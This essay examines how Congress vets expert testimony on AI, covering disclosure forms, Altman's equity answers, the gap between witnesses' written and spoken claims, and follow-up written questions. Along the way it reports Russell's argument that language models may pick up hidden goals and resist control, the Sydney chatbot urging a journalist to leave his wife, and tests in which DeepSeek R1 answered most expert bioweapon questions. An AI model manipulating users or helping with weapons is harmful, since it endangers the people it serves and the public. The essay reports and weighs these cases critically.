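Witnesses sometimes tell a committee more than the rule requires. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified in 2025 to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets and competition in advanced AI. She states in the opening lines of CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* that she served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. This history is relevant to testimony about companies like OpenAI, but she could have left it off her form because the rule covers only current positions.

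### What the rule leaves out

The focus on government money makes sense for a witness who asks Congress to renew a programme that pays their salary. It suits testimony about AI risk less well, because most of the interests involved are private.

The rule does not cover private philanthropy. A witness such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, would have to disclose related government money that the group had received, but not its private donors. A nonprofit funded entirely by one billionaire's donations can truthfully report no money.

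Witnesses don't have to disclose company shares either. A senior employee's shares in an AI company may be worth far more than any grant, and a law that slowed or protected the company could change their value by millions of dollars. The same is true of a professor who holds shares in a former student's start-up. A professor who also advises the start-up must list that role on the form, but not the shares.

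Witnesses must disclose foreign money only if it comes from a government, so a consulting fee from a private Chinese company isn't covered. It is unclear whether investments by state-owned funds are covered. Anthropic, for example, announced in September 2025 that its latest investors included state funds from Singapore and Qatar. The rule doesn't specify whether buying shares is a "payment", or whether money that supports a whole company is related to a hearing on one of its activities.

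Many medical journals require broader disclosure, using a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that covers the same 36 months. Authors must list grants from any source, consulting and speaking fees, patents, leadership roles, and shares or share options. A scientist who publishes a paper on AI and pathogens may therefore have to disclose more to the journal's readers than to a House committee considering a law on the subject.

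Even complete disclosure would not show whether a claim is true. If Graham's form had listed every dollar Anthropic ever received, it still wouldn't show how much of the spying campaign the AI had carried out. Witnesses can be right or badly wrong about AI whatever their financial interest. Running an AI company did not make Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons more or less accurate. His position was a good reason to ask for the data, but only the data could show whether he was right.

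### Altman's equity

The best-known exchange about money at an AI hearing took place in the Senate, where witnesses had no disclosure form to fill out. In May 2023, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman, who was under oath, said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

OpenAI gave a slightly fuller account that summer in a published description of its structure. It said Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full time. In December 2024, Altman said at a *New York Times* conference that he had a tiny amount of equity through the Y Combinator fund. He said he had also once had some through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia,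 but had sold it.

Someone who invests in a fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. On that reading, Altman's answer that he had no equity in OpenAI was accurate, and none of this shows that he meant to mislead anyone. But if he had said that he had no direct equity but a small indirect interest, a senator could have asked how small it was. OpenAI's value was rising so fast that even a tiny fraction of the company could be worth a lot to an ordinary person, though perhaps not to someone already as rich as Altman.

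A House form would not have required Altman to disclose shares in OpenAI, whether he held them directly or indirectly. He would have named OpenAI as the organization he represented and listed his fiduciary roles there as chief executive and director.

The form might also have shown Altman's roles at two nuclear energy companies. In 2023 he chaired both Oklo and Helion, and he had invested $375 million in Helion. AI data centres use huge amounts of electricity, so both companies could benefit if AI grows quickly. It is debatable whether that gives them "an interest in the subject matter" of a hearing on AI oversight, and Altman himself would have decided whether to list them. If he had, senators would have seen his roles but not his $375 million investment.

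Altman disclosed more about his pay and shares in answer to Kennedy's blunt question than he would have on the House form. He would have disclosed still more if Kennedy had asked more precisely about any financial interest, held directly or through a fund, in OpenAI or in companies that do business with it.

### The argument over who pays AI experts

People on both sides of the debate about AI risk accuse the other side's experts of following the money.

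In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also been a major funder of CSET. Critics said the money drew Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Some also suspected that it favoured leading AI companies, since licensing rules justified by extreme risks might keep out smaller competitors. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of those leading companies.

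The organizations involved replied that they didn't tell the fellows what to think or work on. Their defenders add that someone has to fund research on dangers that customers won't pay to avoid, and that a billionaire who only wanted to get richer would be unlikely to fund people who call for restrictions on AI.

The opposite accusation is that technology companies buy friendly expertise. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the computer scientists working on AI at four leading universities, among those whose funding could be traced, had received money from big technology companies. The reply is that these companies have the data and computing power academics need, and that plenty of academics with industry money criticize the industry anyway.

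Both accusations have some merit, but neither refutes a particular claim. Funders often choose people who already agree with them, and a researcher who worried about AI for ten years before receiving a grant did not start worrying because of the money. The grant may still have given that researcher time to write testimony and get to know committee staff, while an equally good researcher with other views had to teach. Funding can therefore affect which opinions Congress hears even if it never changes anybody's mind. Individual disclosure forms are poor at showing this effect. Members would have to check whether most of the witnesses, taken together, depend on the same few funders.

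Even a detailed disclosure may also leave members of Congress unsure whether to take the testimony more or less seriously. If a drug company's consultant praises the company's drug, the likely bias is obvious. But if the head of an AI company says that AI may kill millions of people, the warning may hurt the company by inviting costly rules, or help it by making the product seem powerful and encouraging rules that small competitors can't afford.

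### Does disclosure correct for bias?

People are not very good at allowing for a bias, even when its direction is obvious. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure.

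In one group the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimators knew this in only one of them. These were the approximate averages:

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
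| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may feel freer to do so once the listener has been warned. A suggested number still influences estimators even when they have good reason to ignore it.

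This result is worrying for anyone who hopes disclosure will fix biased testimony, but a hearing differs from the experiment in important ways. The advisers were strangers who would never meet the estimators again, whereas witnesses have reputations and often want to be invited back. Members of Congress have staff and can hear from several witnesses who disagree. They can also ask a witness to explain a suspicious number, which is usually the best way to handle one, but nobody in the experiment could ask an adviser to do so.

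Later findings are more mixed. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or people could decide in private. House disclosures are fairly good in this respect, because the committee posts them online and members can read them without facing the witness.

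In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. This is probably the best argument for the House rule, since a think tank that knows a donation will appear on its experts' forms may decide to refuse it. But the effect depends on having a choice. The chief executive of an AI company can't avoid having an interest in the company, so disclosure can only inform the listener, and the coin experiment suggests that this is its weakest use.

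### Changing the rule

The most ambitious recent proposal was H.Res. 805, introduced in November 2021. According to LegiList's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives to require a witness* (2021), it would have made witnesses disclose certain contracts with specified foreign persons and entities, not only governments. If a committee found that a witness had knowingly and willfully failed to comply, the witness could not have testified before that committee again for three years. The resolution gained 46 cosponsors, but the House Rules Committee never acted on it.

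The proposal would have had both benefits and drawbacks for AI hearings. It would have replaced the general question about fiduciary roles, which the House had added only that January, with one about roles in entities that had received money from specified foreign sources. An officer of an American AI company that had received no such money would no longer have had to list the role. The penalty was also open to abuse, because the committee itself would have judged the witness, and a majority could have used a disputed omission to keep out an expert it disliked.

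POGO recommended making the rule cover all foreign government funding, whether or not it relates to the hearing, requiring witnesses who speak for themselves to disclose their employer's funding, and barring violators from testifying. These changes would fix much of what is wrong with the rule in foreign policy hearings, but they would do little for hearings on AI, where the missing information is mostly about private donors and share ownership.

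Three additional questions would cover most of what is missing: who has paid the witness or the witness's employer for work on the subject in the past 36 months, whether the witness has a financial interest in any company the proposed policy would affect, and what relevant roles the witness held during the same period. Broad ranges would be enough for the amounts, since a member only needs to know whether a holding is worth $5,000 or $5 million. A minimum amount would exclude trivial items, such as a few shares of Microsoft in a retirement fund.

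Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, since being named can expose them to harassment. The Supreme Court took this seriously in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down a California requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. A House committee's request to an invited witness is less coercive, because the witness can decline to appear. But a small charity might decline, and Congress would then hear less from outsiders and more from companies whose interests are already well known. Asking witnesses to name only the donors who supply a large share of their organization's budget would reduce the problem.

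Committees can add disclosure questions without a new House rule. The Foreign Affairs and Natural Resources committees have already added their own, and any chair in either chamber can include such questions in the letter of invitation. If the chair also asked what data supported the witness's main claims, members could check those claims as well as consider whether the witness might be biased.

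## Written statements and the five-minute summary

Witnesses can put data in the written statement, which has room for the sources and qualifications that a five-minute summary leaves out. Neither chamber requires anyone to check its contents, and most people who hear about the testimony hear only the summary.

### Filing on time

Witnesses in both chambers usually have to file a written statement at least a day before the hearing. House committees generally limit spoken testimony to a brief summary of that statement. According to the Congressional Research Service, some committees set the number of minutes in their rules and others let the chair decide. Five minutes is common, which is enough for about 700 words.

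Missing the deadline rarely causes much trouble, since committees can waive it. Even without a waiver, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a House member can't raise a point of order over a late statement and can only object to including it in the hearing record. This penalty is slightly perverse, because it leaves the witness's summary in the record without the evidence that supports it.

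House committees must post the statements online, along with the witnesses' disclosure forms, but they don't have to print them. The printed record of the House Oversight Committee's September 2023 hearing, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), refers readers to the House's online document repository for the written statements. Anyone who relies on the printed volume gets the testimony without its footnotes. The Senate has no chamber-wide requirement to post statements, though the Judiciary Committee posted those from July 2023 on its website and also printed them.

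### Nobody has to check the footnotes

No rule in either chamber requires committee staff to confirm that a paper cited in a written statement exists, or that it supports the claim it is cited for.

Russell's *Written Testimony* (2023) mentions two lawyers whom a court had fined for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. A committee hearing has no opposing side, so an invented reference in a written statement could stay in the record indefinitely unless a staff member or reader looked it up.

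Members read at least some of what witnesses file. In July 2023, Richard Blumenthal said he had read testimony from all three witnesses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, right after Stuart Russell spoke, Blumenthal quoted Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, which Russell had used only in writing. But the remark was an anecdote rather than evidence, and Blumenthal called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based" before anyone had asked a question about them.

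### What Russell left out of his talk

Russell's written statement fills 21 pages of the printed record and has 44 notes. His spoken summary takes up little more than one page. These are two of the claims that appear in both:

| Claim | What he said aloud | What he wrote | Support given only in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models have picked up human goals | They "probably absorb all-too-human goals" | They "may absorb" such goals | An explanation of how this could happen, and one example |
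| Social media algorithms manipulate people | They learned to get clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies" | Theory and simulations "suggest" manipulation | A 2022 paper, and a warning that outsiders can't test the idea at scale |

The first claim matters because an AI system with goals of its own might resist human control. Russell explained in writing how a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, could acquire such goals. The model learns to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals, such as selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. The model may therefore learn to write in pursuit of those goals too, and to keep them separate, as a model trained on several languages keeps the languages separate. Something in a conversation could then activate one of the goals.

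His example was "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

This gives readers something to assess, and the evidence is weaker than "probably" suggests. The Sydney conversation fits Russell's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model was continuing a romantic story like many in its training data. Russell wasn't perfectly consistent in writing either. He wrote that models "may be forming their own objectives", but later that we have no idea what goals they "have acquired", which assumes they have some.

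Russell used the second claim as a real example of AI pursuing a badly chosen objective, the problem he thinks could make humanity lose control of more capable systems. In the written version, he explained that an algorithm rewarded for clicks might gradually change its users' tastes to make them more predictable. He inferred from "common sense" that this would polarize people, since users with extreme views are probably easier to predict. He had co-written the paper he cited. He added that social media companies' secrecy prevented the large experiments that could test the idea. Some pages later, though, he repeated the claim without qualification.

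The qualification mattered. Two days after the hearing, *Science* published an experiment in which Meta let researchers replace some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. The change had no significant effect on polarization. Three months may be too short to detect a slow process, and in a 2025 experiment on X, reordering political posts slightly changed how people felt about the other party. Still, senators who heard only the talk would have thought the claim was much better established than it was.

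The written statement also includes definitions that Russell had no time to give in his five-minute summary. It defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. A note adds that consciousness has nothing to do with the danger, contrary to many films, because a more competent chess program beats a human player whether or not it is conscious. Someone who heard only the summary could easily take "machines taking control" to mean machines becoming conscious.

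Some warnings were stronger in writing than in the spoken summary. Russell didn't mention human extinction in his summary, but he did in his written statement, where he also noted that all three witnesses had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A summary can therefore leave out the most alarming claim as well as the qualifications.

Yoshua Bengio also left an important qualification out of his summary. His *Written Testimony* (2023) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks" and links to his list of arguments for and against worrying about them, but he mentioned neither in his talk. He did quote Sam Altman as telling the subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it could go terribly wrong". In May, Altman had said "quite wrong". The printed records contain both versions, with no note of the difference.

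### What reporters quoted

News coverage of the July hearing mostly quoted what the witnesses said aloud. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) quoted Dario Amodei's warning about biological weapons as he worded it in his spoken summary. The government technology site FedScoop (2023) quoted Russell's remark, made in answer to a question from Blumenthal, that no government agency could match the resources going into AI.

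IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* story, quoted Bengio as saying, "The shorter timeline is more worrisome." This omits the five-year figure in the official transcript, where he said that "the shorter timeframe, say, 5 years, is really worrisome".

People who followed the subject closely also shared the spoken version. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the hearing's passages about existential risk ("X-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its author had expected to find only a handful.

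Reporters have good reasons to quote the spoken summary: the hearing is the news, a spoken sentence is short, and few journalists can read three technical papers before a deadline. But a witness who knows this can put a careful claim in the written statement and a bolder one in the spoken summary, and expect the bolder one to be reported more widely. Russell's and Bengio's omissions look more like ordinary compression than a plan, since neither could have fitted everything into five minutes, but the effect on the public is much the same.

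### Correcting the transcript

House witnesses can't edit the transcript to soften a claim they regret. The Senate's standing rules set no such limit, so the practice there depends on the committee.

A witness who made a real mistake can write to the committee and ask it to put the correction in the record. This is more honest than editing the transcript because readers can see both versions. But the correction may appear hundreds of pages from the mistake, so a reader who looks up the original sentence could easily miss it.

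The two Judiciary transcripts don't look heavily polished. In the May transcript, Blumenthal says Altman ran Y Combinator "from 1914", then corrects himself to 2014. The July transcript gives the name of Bengio's institute, Mila, as "Milo".

Unofficial transcripts appear much sooner and can differ slightly. *AI Regulation* (2023), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs, quotes him as saying that there is "no tradeoff" between safety and innovation. In the official record he says "no real tradeoff", a weaker claim. Hendrix published *Transcript* (2023) on the day of the May hearing, calling it a rush transcript and telling readers to confirm quotes against the video. Quotes from the official version, which came out the following year, are also worth checking against the video.

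### Two copies of Altman's statement

OpenAI also posted its chief executive's written statement on its own website, as Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). The text matches the committee's copy in substance. OpenAI left out his biography, added a link to his later written answers, and changed one numbered note to a lettered one, so the notes after it are numbered differently in the two copies.

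The only confusing difference is the date. OpenAI labelled its version "Submitted: June 22, 2023", more than five weeks after the hearing. But the text refers to a White House meeting in early May as "earlier this month", and its notes list web pages accessed on May 14 and 15. June 22 may be when OpenAI sent the later answers. A reader who trusted the label might wrongly conclude that Altman had revised his testimony after senators questioned him.

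The written statement differs from what Altman said aloud in a more important way. He told the subcommittee under oath that before releasing any new system, OpenAI engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". In the written statement, he said OpenAI engages them "for feedback". He also described there how experts looked for problems in GPT-4 and how a "preliminary" outside evaluation tested whether it could carry out certain actions by itself, but he didn't call either of these an audit.

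He may have used the word loosely, but an audit normally means a systematic examination against a standard, which is more than feedback. This was also a factual claim about his own company, so OpenAI could have documented it. A senator who had compared the two versions could have asked who the auditors were.

About 45 of the 50 references in Altman's written statement lead at least partly to material by OpenAI, its investment fund or its researchers. For example, he cited OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4 for his claim that the model refuses requests for prohibited content more than 99% of the time. Citing the company's own material is better than citing nothing, because it gives outsiders a document to examine, but readers still have to find out whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the claim.

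### How a three-hour hearing filled 1,481 pages

The May hearing began at 10 a.m. and ended at 12:54 p.m. The contents list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record shows how the pages divide:

| Part of the record | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What people said at the hearing | 56 | 4% |
| Witness list and three written statements | 29 | 2% |
| Written questions and answers, with an attachment | 89 | 6% |
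| One report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy | 1,266 | 85% |
| Nine other submissions | At least 41 | 3% |

The report that takes up most of the record is from April 2023 and is apparently the group's annual survey of national AI policies. Reading it at two minutes a page would take 42 hours. Blumenthal also submitted the nine other items, two of which came from the same group. The others included letters from the AI company Stability AI, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, and Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

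The July record is much shorter. Josh Hawley submitted its only outside document, a *Wall Street Journal* article about the people who clean up ChatGPT's output. The July witnesses gave the more detailed warnings about catastrophe, so the size of a record doesn't show how much evidence it contains about AI risk.

### How a document gets in

At a hearing, a member normally asks for unanimous consent to put a document in the record, and the chair admits it by saying "without objection". Nobody has to read the document first, and colleagues seldom object, partly because they want the same courtesy for their own documents.

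The chair can also add material after a hearing ends. One letter Blumenthal submitted for the May record, from the engineers' association IEEE-USA, is dated May 22, six days after the hearing. In the House, committees print supplementary materials that they have "approved", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. Approving material for printing doesn't require anyone to judge whether it is correct.

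Members can even add their own writing to the hearing record. *Trustworthy AI*, the House Science Committee's record of a hearing on managing AI's risks, includes in its appendix "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species" by Brad Sherman, a California Democrat. Sherman's piece follows written answers from an official of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a reader who found it there might assume that it had similar technical backing.

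The word "testimony" doesn't reliably indicate that the author was a witness, either. The appendix to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a hearing that March, contains "Peterson testimony submitted by Senator Johnson", apparently from somebody who was not a witness that day. It appears alongside statements from two outside groups, Data & Society and the R Street Institute.

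"Submitted to Congress" means only that somebody sent a document, and "in the hearing record" means only that a committee kept it. Describing such a document as "in the Congressional Record" is often wrong, because the *Congressional Record* is a separate publication that mainly covers House and Senate floor debates. Members can insert outside material there too, so even a correct reference doesn't show that anyone in Congress checked the document or agreed with it.

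### Keeping the space and labelling what fills it

An open record is useful because committees invite only a few witnesses, and a written submission is the main way for anyone else to answer them. Stackhouse was never likely to testify beside Altman, the head of OpenAI, but his letter is in the same volume as Altman's testimony. Claims about catastrophic risk also need more space than most, because the evidence may involve several technical steps that a five-minute summary can't cover. People can criticize Russell's argument about hidden goals mainly because he wrote it out.

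Witnesses don't have to use their written statements to present evidence. A witness can fill 20 pages with confident assertions, and the committee will print them in the same format as a careful study. A weak claim may even be harder to catch in a long statement, since staff with a day to read three statements can't check every footnote. A document submitted after the hearing gets even less scrutiny, because no one can question its author about it at the hearing.

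Committees don't have enough experts to review every submission for accuracy, and the majority would control the review, just as it would control any screening of witnesses. A short page limit would keep out 1,200-page reports but could also keep out the data behind a forecast.

Clearer labels would be safer and almost free. Committees could print outside submissions in a separate volume, each labeled at the top with who submitted it and a note that the committee has not checked it. They could also ask witnesses to begin their written statements with a single page listing their main claims, the source for each, and whether that source comes from the witness's own organization. A senator with such a page for Russell's statement could have quickly seen that the claim about social media rested on theory and simulations, and asked him about it while he was still under oath.

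## Written questions after the hearing

Members who run out of time at a hearing can follow up in writing with questions for the record (QFRs). QFRs should be Congress's best tool for checking a technical claim about AI, because a member has room to ask a detailed question and the witness has weeks to find an exact number. In practice, witnesses often reply in generalities, and members seldom get to ask again.

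### Who asks, and by when

According to *Questions for the Record (QFRs)* (2026), an explainer by the medical research advocacy group Research!America, committee staff usually give members a deadline a few days after the hearing to submit questions. Staff then send the questions to the witnesses, who typically get two to four weeks to answer.

Members can send questions even if they missed the hearing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sent Sam Altman three questions after the May 2023 hearing, though he did not sit on the subcommittee and the Senate Judiciary Committee does not list him among the senators present. Committee staff may draft the questions, and outsiders can suggest them. A scientist who thinks a witness exaggerated can therefore get a challenge into the hearing record without being invited to testify, by persuading one member's office to send it.

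Deadlines vary a good deal. At the end of the May 2025 hearing at which Altman testified, the Senate Commerce Committee gave senators one week to submit questions and witnesses two more weeks to reply. At the 2023 Judiciary hearings, Richard Blumenthal announced only how long the record would stay open. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's rules for 2021–22, members had ten business days to submit questions, and the chair could not close the record until at least 120 days after sending the questions to witnesses.

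### Can a witness refuse?

Neither chamber has a general rule that requires witnesses to answer written questions. An invited expert who ignores them risks little more than annoying the committee, although knowingly lying in an answer may be a crime. A committee that badly wanted the information could subpoena documents or call the witness back, but few would do so over one unanswered question about a test score.

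Senators have more power over people who need their votes than over the head of an AI company, who isn't waiting to be confirmed. The Senate Finance Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021) contains follow-up answers from nominees to senior Treasury posts, so senators do sometimes get a second round of answers.

Even a nominee can give a vague answer if the question is vague. In February 2025, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, asked Michael Kratsios, the nominee for White House science adviser, how he would approach AI regulation. Kratsios (2025), in *Republican Questions for the Record*, replied that he would work with government, industry and academia on "a balanced approach".

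### Who writes the answers

Several officials usually contribute to a government agency's answers. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Track and Monitor Responses to Congressional Correspondence* (2022), an audit of the Justice Department by Congress's auditors, reports that the office with the relevant expertise normally drafts a reply. Other officials then review it for accuracy and for consistency with the department's usual practice on requests from Congress.

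The Interior Department has described a similar process. E&E News reported that when House Republicans complained that the department's answers were late, its congressional liaison replied that teams across the government worked to make them "accurate and consistent with administration policy". Under such a process, if a government scientist tells a committee that an AI model is dangerous, the written follow-up may give the administration's view instead of the scientist's.

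Companies rarely explain how they prepare their written answers. A professor probably writes the answers alone, while a chief executive has policy staff and lawyers to do it. Altman gave two senators the same five paragraphs in reply to different questions, which suggests that a policy team wrote them rather than Altman himself.

### Slow answers and slower printing

Four sets of answers give some idea of how long the process takes. Two are about AI, both titled *Questions for the Record*. One is by Altman (2023) and the other is by Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. The two on other subjects are *Majority Questions for the Record* by Mazanec (2023), who was then director of the Congressional Research Service, and *Response to Questions for the Record* by McTigue (2022), who worked at GAO.

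| Witness | Hearing | Answers | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazanec | April 26, 2023 | May 30, 2023 | 34 |
| Altman | May 16, 2023 | June 22, 2023 | 37 |
| Clark | June 25, 2025 | September 10, 2025 | 77 |
| McTigue | March 29, 2022 | October 4, 2022 | 189 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee caused most of the longest delay. It took 175 days to send McTigue eight questions, and he answered them in 14 days. Clark's answers don't show when he received his questions, so late questions may also explain his 77 days.

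Committees may post answers online before printing them. Altman's answers are on the Judiciary Committee's website, and Clark's are on Congress's website. House committees may also print the answers with the rest of the hearing record, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

The printed record takes even longer. A typesetter's mark on the Senate Commerce Committee's record of its May 8, 2025 hearing is dated August 25, so the record came out at least 109 days after the hearing. The record of the Judiciary subcommittee's May 2023 hearing was printed in 2024, more than seven months after the hearing. If the record of the Senate Homeland Security hearing of September 30, 2026 takes as long as the faster of these two, it won't be out before mid-January 2027.

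There seems to be no good count of how often witnesses answer written questions. GAO could not report the Justice Department's response rate because the department's data were too incomplete. It did quote a senator's complaint that more than 20 witnesses from the department and the FBI had left some or all of their questions unanswered between 2017 and 2020. It also found that the FBI took an average of two and a half months to deal with each of 194 letters from Congress about its work. These figures may be a poor guide to AI companies because law enforcement agencies often have investigations to protect.

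The limited evidence about AI witnesses suggests that they reply to written questions. According to the contents list of the May 2023 record, senators sent nine sets of questions to the three witnesses, who answered all nine. The content of the answers is a bigger problem than a failure to reply.

### What writing is good for

Written questions suit technical claims because witnesses can't be expected to remember every detail. If a senator asks a chief executive how many questions were in a safety test, "I'd have to check" is an honest answer at a hearing, but a weak one in a written reply three weeks later. A written question can define its terms, which makes it harder to give an answer that is technically true but misleading. Witnesses can also attach a data table or a 60-page report to their answers.

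In *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office quotes her telling the witnesses that "five minutes will not suffice" and that she would send questions for the record.

The same features help a witness who would rather not answer. The three weeks that let a witness look up a number also give a lawyer time to remove it. At a hearing, a senator can interrupt, as Josh Hawley often does, when a witness strays from the question. A written answer that strays goes into the record without interruption, usually after reporters have moved on, and the member who asked may never read it.

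A written question lacks the surprise of a live one, so it is probably a poor way to ask about motives or past conduct, where surprise matters a lot. Surprise matters much less when the question is about how a company ran an experiment. The witness can still evade the question, but if a member asks for a number and the reply doesn't give one, any reader can see that.

### Altman's answers of June 22, 2023

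Four senators sent Altman ten questions after his sworn testimony in May 2023. Four were about AI risk and safety testing, four were about copyright and the people whose work trains AI, one was about children, and one was about legal liability.

No senator submitted a written question about Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal, who had pressed him on his worst nightmare at the hearing, used his one written question to ask how AI companies should compensate artists and journalists.

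John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked Altman about his pay, sent three of the four questions on risk. He first asked what Congress should consider when writing a law on AI. Altman wrote that existing laws already apply to AI and that companies could make voluntary commitments in the meantime. For the most capable future models, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing, under which companies might have to assess a model's risks before releasing it. He admitted that nobody had settled how to define such models. The answer repeats his position from the hearing in a little more detail. It adds no evidence, though Kennedy had asked for an opinion.

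Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked which "specific guardrails and/or regulations" Altman supported. Altman sent him the same answer he had sent Kennedy, word for word. It partly answers the question because it names some regulations, but it lacks the specifics Durbin asked for, such as a particular test or limit.

In his second question, which was much better, Kennedy asked for a list of the evaluations OpenAI uses to look for dangerous capabilities in a model. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, the safety report OpenAI had published with the model in March, and gave page numbers for its list of safety challenges, the details of the evaluations and the measures OpenAI took in response. The printed record includes an attachment of about 60 pages that is evidently this card.

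This answer adds the most evidence of the four, but Kennedy asked for evaluations, which are tests with results, and it offers a list of safety challenges, which are topics such as cybersecurity. On weapons, the card reports that expert testers found GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon, though it could make some information easier to find than a search engine does. The card describes that testing in words and gives no score. It was already public, and Altman had cited it in his written statement, so a staff member could have read it before the hearing.

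In his third question, Kennedy asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before OpenAI deploys it. Altman didn't give one. He wrote that a safety board reviews models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models similar to those already released. He added that OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, and at other times judges whether its understanding of the risks has "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

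I would not call this a simple evasion.

Altman's description suggests that OpenAI had no fixed list in June 2023 and released its most important models on the judgement of a committee. That would be significant for a leading AI company, but he never stated it directly. He also left out the percentages, who sat on the board and whether it had ever stopped a release. These were obvious subjects for follow-up, but the printed record contains no second round of questions.

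### Altman again in 2025

Nine senators sent Altman written questions after the May 2025 hearing, and the Senate Commerce Committee printed his answers. A few answer the question directly, but others clearly evade it.

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman of his prediction that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. Wicker asked what should be done to prevent this, whether Congress should ban it, and what OpenAI was doing about it in its own systems. Altman wrote about free expression, "robust guardrails" and models that don't "have an agenda", but didn't mention persuasion. Wicker had made this omission easier by opening with a long passage about left-wing bias in chatbots, which Altman could respond to instead.

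Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary safety commitments it had made under President Biden. Altman replied that OpenAI "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, without saying whether it still maintained the commitments. Schatz then asked the same about commitments companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This time Altman wrote that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them, and linked to a progress report. Because he answered the second question directly, his vagueness on the first seems deliberate. He may not have wanted to endorse commitments associated with Biden while the Trump administration was undoing Biden's AI policy.

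A narrow question can't force a witness to answer, but it makes a refusal easy to notice. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how many gigawatt-hours OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.1. Altman replied with two paragraphs on efficiency but gave no figure. When Markey asked whether the company used backup diesel generators, Altman wrote that it was not currently using any.

### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek

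The most useful written answer about a catastrophic risk came from Anthropic, and it weakened the claim it was meant to support.

In June 2025, Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later sent him five written questions. In the first, she recalled his testimony about Anthropic's internal tests of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. In her summary, R1 answered questions about biological weapons "with minimal refusal", even when the user's malicious intent was clear, while American models such as Anthropic's Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". She asked how urgent the threat was and how Congress should get foreign models tested before they spread in the US.

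Clark reported the results of a test in which Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about making biological weapons to R1-0528, an updated version of R1 from May 2025. Specialists had rated all 24 questions "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

| Model | Refused | Did not refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
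| One Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% |
| The other Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% |

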